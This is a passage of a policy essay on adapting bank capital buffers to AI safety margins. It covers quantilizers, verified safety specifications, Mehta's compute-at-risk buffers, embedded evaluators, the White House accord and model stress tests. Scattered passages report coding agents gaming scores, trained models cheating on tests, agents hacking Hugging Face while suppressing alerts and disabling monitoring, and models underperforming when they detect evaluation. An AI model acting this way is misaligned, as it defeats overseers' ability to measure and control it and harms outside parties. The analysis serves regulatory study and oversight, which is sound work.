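For coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, a limit could apply to the number of steps. *SpecBench* (2026) found that such agents raised their measured score without any real improvement in 73.8% of evaluations on one set of tasks and 46.8% on another. The gap between measured and real performance widened as agents were given more steps, while most of the legitimate gains came in the early steps. One countermeasure reduced the rate on the first set from 78.5% to about 60% at some settings and had no effect at others, so a rule that merely required companies to use it would not achieve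 much.

Restraint can even improve performance. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small language models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating, and the models learned to cheat. Changing the training signal to discourage this cut the smaller model's rate of cheating from 79.0% to 18.1%. Its score on LeetCode, a set of programming problems, rose from 11.5 to 20.1, and its results on two other tests also improved. But the training environment was designed to reward cheating, so the experiment shows the benefit of removing a known flaw. Limiting optimization when the objective is nearly right could affect performance quite differently.

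Carey's older experiments tested quantilizers themselves on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In all three, a full optimizer scored highly on a flawed objective but did badly on the real one. In pinball, for instance, it trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points forever. The quantilizers beat the optimizers on all three tasks. Compared with imitating human players, though, a quantilizer did substantially better only at hopping, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse at the other two. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which overstates these results.

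None of this shows what a safety margin would cost a commercial system. The parcel company's objective is imperfect but less flawed than the robots' scores, because its software does save driver-hours, though some of those hours come out of people's rest. A larger q would probably cost the company between nothing and the $1,100 a day given above.

### A verified safety specification

A quantilizer limits harms that nobody has listed. Another approach is to define the harms in advance and require a guarantee that the system avoids them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of such designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. The resulting guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates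 the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it does.

The regulator would set that probability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could fix the permitted yearly frequency of accidents of each size, similar to the Basel formula's standard of one year in a thousand. They compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

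Testing alone gives weaker assurance. If a self-driving van covers a million miles without an accident, its accident rate is probably below one per million miles, but we can be 95% sure only that it is below three per million. Even that holds only while other drivers behave as they did in the test, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around such vehicles once they are used to them.

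The reliability of a proof depends on the accuracy of the world model, and small errors add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in 10,000 per delivery. The guarantee is then 98.5% for one driver's 150 deliveries and 61% for the company's 5,000 deliveries in a day. Guaranteeing 99.9% for a whole day would require ε to be at most one in five million.

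The margin can be built into the world model. Nobody can predict exactly what a child beside the road will do. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. If the set includes a child running out from behind a parked car, the van has to pass the school slowly enough to stop. A larger set makes the vans safer and slower, so a regulator could set the margin by deciding which behaviours to include.

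The specification must also be possible to satisfy completely. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude open-ended goals so that a system has no pressure to go further once it meets the specification. For example, a delivery system can fully satisfy "no driver works more than four and a half hours without a break," but not "minimize the minutes per delivery."

The company will still want the fastest plan that meets its specification. Suppose the specification covers breaks, working hours and speed limits but not which streets the vans use. One plan takes 940 driver-hours and avoids the school, and another takes 935 but sends vans past the school at closing time. Both meet the specification, so the software picks the faster one. Banks faced the same choice under Basel I, which gave all company loans the same risk weight. An incomplete specification treats everything it permits as equally safe, so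 an optimizer will tend to find the permitted action with the most unlisted harm when that harm saves time.

Adding a rule about schools helps, as finer risk weights did, but the vans may then go past the nursing home instead. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. Engineers already write limited specifications, around level 3, for drones, medical devices and collision avoidance in robots. At level 4, a specification uses a neural network to recognize concepts that are hard to define, such as a residential street. The network's mistakes then become part of the rule, as rating agencies' mistakes did when capital requirements relied on their ratings.

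For a general-purpose chatbot the task is much harder. A rule against harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a model of what each user does with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that AI systems able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. That is less convincing for a regulator, because a system may predict the world well without giving people a model they can read, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict.

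The two approaches complement each other, much as risk weights and the leverage ratio do. A specification can forbid known dangers but doesn't cover unlisted ones, which a quantilizer limits in proportion to the reference without forbidding any. The parcel company could discard every plan that breaks the specification and pick at random from the best tenth of those that remain. If 80% of the dispatchers' plans pass, the limit on harm from unlisted dangers rises from 10 times to 12.5 times the dispatchers' average.

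### Mehta's buffers for frontier AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) models its proposal directly on Basel III. The proposal covers frontier models, the most capable general systems, when their developers use them internally for research and production. Its buffers are testing, audits and restrictions on use, so they do not limit how hard a model optimizes. Of these proposals, it makes the most detailed attempt to decide how much margin a particular system needs, using three measures to set the amount.

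Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do, and corresponds to risk-weighted assets:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it can affect. A and R both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

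Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = Σ h × ι × α

Here h is each team's hours, ι is its independence from the developer, and α is its access to the model, which counts as 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to retrain it, and 0.2 for ordinary use through an interface. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model refuses dangerous requests and follows policy under adversarial prompts and on long tasks. Mehta gives no formula for the score.

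He applies the measures to a hypothetical Model X, a research agent that about 400 employees use. It has broad access to software tools and can write to a system that feeds the developer's products.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR, best estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | Top tier from 5 × 10²⁵ |
| ECAR, cautious estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Top tier from 5 × 10²⁵ |
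| CRTH | 360 + 196 + 32 | 588 hours | At least 1,000 |
| ARS | Result of the test suite | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The tier depends on the cautious estimate, which uses the upper ends of the ranges for autonomy and reach so that a developer who reveals less faces a stricter requirement. Model X fails on the other measures too. The developer must cut most of the model's outside connections and suspend its access to the product pipeline until an independent audit. The developer also may not add users or tools, and has to pay for an independent evaluation. Mehta stresses that all the thresholds are illustrative, and the paper contains no experiments.

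His example doesn't quite match his explanation. He says Model X falls in the top tier because its developer only partly disclosed the model's tools, which widens the range for autonomy. But if the developer disclosed everything and autonomy were exactly 0.70, the cautious estimate would be 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.25, or 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is still in the top tier. The uncertainty about reach is enough by itself to keep it there. When tiers have sharp cutoffs, a developer can therefore disclose more about one factor without moving to a lower tier.

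The weights on testing hours create better incentives. Model X's own staff spent 1,200 hours on tests, which count as 360 because their independence is rated 0.3. Contractors' 400 hours count as 196, and a national AI safety institute's 80 hours count as 32 because the institute had limited access. To make up the missing 412 hours, the developer would need about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, 1,030 from the institute with its present access, or 412 from the institute with full access. Giving the institute full access is therefore the quickest way to comply. Mehta adds that hours spent repeating old attacks should count for less.

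Scaling autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leader is a weakness, because an unchanged model's ECAR falls when a competitor releases a more autonomous system. If the most autonomous system became twice as autonomous by this measure, the upper estimate of Model X's autonomy would drop from 0.85 to about 0.43, its cautious ECAR would halve to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the top tier. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage. He would also tighten requirements across the industry whenever capabilities surge, as the countercyclical buffer does when lending surges. A large enough adjustment might offset the effect. Using a fixed scale would avoid the problem.

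Mehta calls gaming the most structurally important way his system could fail, and takes his remedies from the response to banks' optimistic risk models:

- standard tables for assigning the autonomy and reach factors, so that any trained evaluator would arrive at the same figures;
- publication of both the developer's own ECAR and the standard one, so that outsiders can see the gap;
- audits by third parties, with penalties for material misreporting.

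He says the standard tables would serve as an output floor but does not say how high the floor would be. Basel's figure of 72.5% would be too low here. If the standard ECAR of Model X were 6.4 × 10²⁵, the floor would be 4.6 × 10²⁵, and a developer could avoid the top tier with a low enough estimate of its own. A simpler rule would use the higher of the standard figure and the developer's estimate.

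Developers can also lower ECAR by sandboxing a model, which cuts it off from other systems. A very capable model with no reach would score almost zero, but its developer could connect it to other systems the day after the assessment. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of R for the most capable models and recalculates ECAR whenever a model's reach changes.

He also argues that a developer cannot escape the buffers by testing less, since a low CRTH raises the requirement. He is right about the hours, but the robustness score is easier to game. It comes from a standing set of tests, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them, just as a bank can adapt to a stress test whose model it has seen. Using tests the developer has never seen would make this harder, but it would also make scores less comparable from one year to the next.

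## Whether AI has the conditions that made bank buffers enforceable

A margin like those in the previous section protects people only if someone can check it and penalize a company that falls short. Several conditions helped regulators enforce bank capital rules: accounts that auditors can test, inspectors with a legal right of entry, automatic penalties, the same rules for competing banks, public guarantees that banks do not want to lose, and governments that remembered a crisis.

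An AI rule could apply to two kinds of company. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable general models. Many other companies, like the parcel company, use optimizing software in ordinary markets and may not have built it. Some of the conditions that made bank buffers enforceable exist for these companies but not for frontier developers.

### Something an auditor can check

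Because a bank's balance sheet has to balance, the example bank can hide a loss of 10 on its loans only by overstating some asset by 10. An auditor can look for that asset by writing to borrowers. Most entries also appear in somebody else's records, since each customer has a statement showing what the bank owes.

Mehta concedes that capability is not a conserved quantity of this kind, so auditors have no accounting identity to check. If a developer gives a research agent a new tool, the agent may become much more dangerous even though no other figure in the developer's records has to change.

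Computing power is the closest thing AI has to an auditable quantity. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and the data centre and the electricity supplier keep their own records of the work. But it is about as crude a measure of danger as total assets are of a bank's risk. Mehta's formula refines it with factors for autonomy and reach, which outsiders cannot check in the same way.

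An AI system can itself interfere with the records, which a loan cannot do, though bankers sometimes falsify accounts. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI because its agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

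The parcel company is much easier to audit. An inspector could load last Tuesday's parcels into a sealed copy of its routing software, run the software a thousand times, and check whether the plan the company used was typical of the q it reported. Some of the harm also leaves a separate record. European law requires heavier commercial vehicles to carry a tachograph, a device that records driving time, so an inspector can verify drivers' breaks without trusting the software.

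Regulators could avoid the measurement problem by requiring developers to have more equity, which accountants already know how to measure. A developer with more equity could pay for more of the damage it caused. However, money cannot undo a death. The requirement would also encourage safer models only if it rose with a model's danger, which somebody would still have to measure.

### Inspectors with access

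Bank examiners can demand a bank's files, and the bank cannot edit their report. Outside evaluators work inside AI developers by invitation. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee level" access.

Anthropic started in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information, and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Its other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish.

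OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will study, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the shortest engagement.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access |
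| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
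| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

NPR found in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's pilot is much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the pilot falls short of the promise, though he welcomes the pilot and thinks the partners are credible.

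The terms on what Apollo may publish matter as much as its access. Apollo may not publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that colleagues switched off a monitor for a weekend. An examiner with a bank examiner's powers could demand the logs. If Apollo cannot find them and OpenAI will not confirm the account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions.

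Employees also need to feel safe talking to inspectors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A legal duty to answer inspectors' questions would make clear what employees are allowed to say.

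Six people are also very few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, and that large banks have resident teams with decades of practice. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

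The developers also choose their evaluators, much as the issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle who will pay for a much larger staff of evaluators. The United States addresses this problem in banking by having national banks pay for their examiners through fees that the regulator sets.

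Inspectors also need to be present early in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from a developer's internal use of a model, often long before release, and depend on the controls around that use. Bank supervisors likewise examine how a bank makes loans as well as the loans themselves.

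Many countries already have labour and transport inspectors who are allowed to enter the parcel company's depot. Few of them can read routing software, but they would need far less expertise than an inspector of a frontier developer.

### Penalties that start by themselves

A bank that falls into its buffer must limit dividends and bonuses without a supervisor having to decide. Anthropic's original safety policy also had a trigger, a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company replaced this with published roadmaps and risk reports, and it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* quotes the company as saying it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". A cautious bank would face the same pressure if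 there were no capital rule. A company can remove a trigger it set for itself, and it has the strongest reasons to do so when the trigger is about to take effect.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

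The accord now has deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Deadlines make failures visible, much as the Basel Committee's published grades do, but there is no stated penalty for missing one.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million. But the Commission must first investigate and show a breach, so it may hesitate to impose a fine, as bank supervisors do.

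Lawsuits are slower and less predictable. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would be $200,000 if a court counted only the 80 incidents in which the state says OpenAI lost control of its systems, and far higher if it counted every misled customer. California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them.

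An automatic penalty for developers would need a trigger that is hard to dispute, such as a missing audit report. A law could bar a developer from starting a larger training run or paying executive bonuses until it had a signed report. Existing customers would not notice, just as depositors do not notice when a bank cuts its dividend. But a developer could comply by finding a lenient auditor, so the law would also have to specify who may sign.

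### One rule for every rival

OpenAI responded to the California lawsuit by saying that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but penalizing one developer does give its rivals an advantage. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* explains that a company that spends more time on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors it needs to pay for the next model. OpenAI reduced its testing time before releases.

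OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warns that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. A $10 million audit costs 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $100 million. Mehta would therefore scale requirements to a developer's capability and footprint, with the strictest tier for "systemically important" developers, as the G-SIB surcharge does for banks.

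Without a national law, American rules will differ by state. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. A large state or trading bloc can still regulate developers based elsewhere by setting conditions for selling to its residents. American and British authorities used this approach against Japanese banks in 1987, and the EU's AI Act uses it now. But Mehta points out that the act leaves tools a developer uses only internally largely outside any formal regime. The Hugging Face attack began in a test environment inside OpenAI, so a rule that applies only to products on sale would not have covered it.

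Countries have so far gone no further than talks. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. The Group of Ten's central bankers had reached about the same stage in 1984, four years before Basel I, but they had fewer reasons to distrust each other. Their governments were mostly allies and did not regard bank lending as a military technology. An AI agreement would need fewer parties, because most frontier developers are in two countries. But control over market access gives governments less leverage over AI developers than over banks, since a Chinese developer that publishes its model for anyone to download needs no one's permission to expand abroad.

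The parcel company is better placed under a national rule than the banks were. Delivering a parcel in Lyon requires a van there, so a French rule on routing software would bind every carrier that delivers in the city, including foreign ones. Software that sets prices for an online shop or trades securities can be moved abroad more easily.

### A public benefit in return

Banks accept inspection partly because the state gives them deposit insurance, which lets them borrow cheaply. A bank that loses it can hardly stay in business. Frontier developers have nothing comparable to lose. They get government contracts, but a developer could give those up and keep its other customers.

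California may depend on AI developers as much as they depend on the state. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, so this dependence does not rule out enforcement, but it gives officials a reason to be careful.

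Limits on liability could serve as the benefit developers get in return for keeping a safety margin. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies, and has to report within 120 days of its creation in early October. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage it would have to pay for. A law that capped liability at $5 billion for developers with a required safety margin would save the developer an average of $150 million a year, which might pay for the margin. But if the accident happened, the victims or taxpayers would bear the other $15 billion, and the developer would have less reason to prevent it. Deposit insurance created the same problem, and governments then needed capital requirements to contain it.

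Some companies that use AI already need a licence from a public authority to operate. In many countries road hauliers must have one, and a regulator could make a safety margin a condition of keeping it.

### The memory of a crisis

Every major tightening of bank capital followed losses that voters could see. Congress passed the 1983 lending act a year after Mexico stopped paying its debts, and Basel III followed the crash of 2008. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The response so far has mainly been voluntary commitments and the accord, along with an FTC investigation and the California lawsuit. Only five months have passed, so a law may still follow, but the attack did not cost millions of people their jobs or homes, as the 2008 crash did.

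A lack of crises also makes the margin harder to set. Economists have data on more than 150 banking crises, yet their estimates of the best level of bank capital still differ by a factor of two or more. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* warns that AI has no such history, so risk measures copied from finance may miss crucial dangers. Calculating the net benefit of bank capital requires an estimate of how much it lowers the yearly probability of a crisis, and for frontier AI any such estimate would be a guess.

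The benefit of a safety margin is easier to measure where harms are frequent and small, because the data are much better. Insurers and police forces, for example, have records of van accidents, and a regulator could compare them before and after a change in routing software. A rule based on measured yearly savings might also last longer than one based on the memory of a crisis, which fades. Congress loosened the bank rules only ten years after 2008.

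### Prices, rescues and time

Mehta names three more things that banks have and AI developers lack. One is a market that continually prices their risk. When investors grew nervous about conduits in August 2007, the premium on the conduits' overnight paper jumped within a day, for anyone to see. An AI developer's value mostly reflects its expected revenue, and no widely traded security pays out when a model misbehaves. The lack of such a market may matter less to regulators than it seems, since prices gave little warning before 2007 and guarantees make prices less sensitive to risk.

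AI's lack of a lender of last resort is more serious. When bank buffers failed, central banks could lend, and in 2023 the American government promised to protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. Mehta notes that there is no equivalent tool for containing a misaligned system that spreads. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers, but not copies that other people have downloaded. Because there would be no backstop if the safety margin failed, the case for a large margin is stronger than in banking. A small consolation is that developers cannot count on a rescue, so they have one less reason to take excessive risks.

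The third condition is time. Credit booms build up over years, while Mehta puts the cycle of AI capability at weeks to quarters. Basel I took four years to negotiate and another four to take full effect. Even the countercyclical buffer gives banks up to a year's notice. If a dangerous capability doubled every six months, it would be four times as large after a full year's notice. Mehta instead proposes a Capability Surge Index, which would track how fast the leading developers' total ECAR was rising, along with tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that failed one of those tests would face tighter controls without waiting for the index. INSEAD Knowledge proposes that regulators and companies respond to a serious incident within a day, whereas the liquidity coverage ratio is meant to cover 30 days of stress.

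Because of these gaps, ratios and tiers could look rigorous but give false assurance, an objection Mehta himself raises. By his numbers, Model X's best-estimate ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. If autonomy and reach could each be wrong by a factor of two, the true value could be anywhere from 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 12.6 × 10²⁵. A report giving only the best estimate would put the model in a lower tier, and readers might take that as evidence of safety. Silicon Valley Bank's 12% capital ratio misled people in the same way, even though every bond behind it had a market price.

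Mehta replies that his metrics are tools to calibrate and possibly disprove in pilot exercises, and that he is borrowing the function of the Basel rules, not their form. This is a good answer while the metrics remain in a pilot. It would fail if a legislature wrote untested thresholds into law, which a government might do under pressure after an accident. He also admits that neither of the two American agencies he would put in charge has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents, so the pilot would be voluntary.

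### Where a margin could be easier to enforce than a capital ratio

Some features of AI make safety margins easier to enforce. The United States has thousands of banks, but a handful of developers supply the models that many companies use. If the parcel company and its rivals all rented their planning software from the same supplier, a limit on how many candidate plans the supplier generated would apply to every carrier at once, and inspectors would need to visit one office instead of hundreds of depots.

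Changing the margin is also quick. Banks need years to adjust to a much higher capital requirement, but an AI company can change its software from q = 0.01 to q = 0.1 in an afternoon, and change it back if the rule turns out to be a mistake. A regulator could therefore try a margin for six months and measure the losses it causes, which no one could do with bank capital. But a company could also restore the old setting after the inspector left, much as banks shrink their balance sheets on reporting dates, so regulators would need continuous logs.

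Users can also get around a limit applied at the supplier. If the supplier may generate at most 10 candidate plans per request, the parcel company could send ten requests and keep the best answer, in effect choosing the best of 100 plans. This would raise the ceiling on harm from 10 to 100 times the reference's average. The supplier could count requests, but it would not know which ones belonged to the same decision. A company could also switch to a model it downloads and runs itself.

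Concentration can also make enforcement harder, because a few suppliers can lobby together and a government may be reluctant to stop a model on which thousands of businesses depend. Businesses that rely on the same or similar models also share their faults. Mehta gives the example of a technique that bypasses one developer's safeguards and works on similar systems elsewhere, before any company has finished its review.

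### Stress tests for models

A stress test would not need a single ratio. An agency would give every frontier model the same difficult tasks, such as managing a network where breaking a rule is the quickest way to finish, and would tighten controls on models that did badly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a step in this direction. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw records of the models' reasoning. METR assessed companies instead of individual releases and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. Participants approved which non-public information METR disclosed, whereas the Federal Reserve publishes bank results without needing the banks' approval.

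The tasks would have to stay secret and change from year to year. Before 2008, the American regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee mortgages, had to publish the details of its stress test and did not update the model with new data. Both companies passed comfortably and then needed about $190 billion of public money.

A hidden test may still give misleading results, because models can behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Mehta cites research in which frontier models deliberately underperformed when they recognized that they were being evaluated. By contrast, a mortgage does not become less likely to default when a regulator examines it. Testers can make the tasks more realistic or draw them from the developer's own records, but using those records again requires access inside the company.

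### Supervised self-regulation

Brokers in the United States answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a similar body for AI developers. It could require expert testing before a model's release. Industry fees would let it pay market wages, which government agencies usually cannot, and developers' staff would serve on the committees that write audit rules. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whose appointments the supervising agency would approve.

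The proposal addresses two of the weaknesses described above, the shortage of qualified inspectors and the lack of a common rule. But FINRA oversees about 3,000 firms, so no single firm dominates it, while an AI body might have six members, all very large. If the six signatories of the White House accord each had a seat, the board would need at least seven independent directors to outvote them. The proposal acknowledges the risk of capture but argues that developers already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least make that influence public.

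FINRA's authority also depends on law. A broker that deals with the public generally has to join, so expulsion can end its business. The accord relies on self-regulation but has neither compulsory membership nor a supervising agency. INSEAD Knowledge finds that hardly any attempt at self-regulation in the technology industry has succeeded, and recommends outside oversight in addition to strong internal controls.

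The new body would still have to decide what to require. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with broad principles, such as requiring frontier systems to be safe and secure, under close oversight by regulators and third parties. Regulators would add more specific rules as they gained expertise. This approach assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, which seems right while nobody agrees on how to measure a model's danger.

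However, principles are hard to enforce. A developer and a regulator can argue for a year about whether a system was "secure", and no penalty can start automatically while they do. Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could be specific from the start. Regulators can require developers to admit inspectors, preserve logs and report incidents within a fixed number of hours without agreeing on how to measure danger, and an inspector can check compliance the same day.
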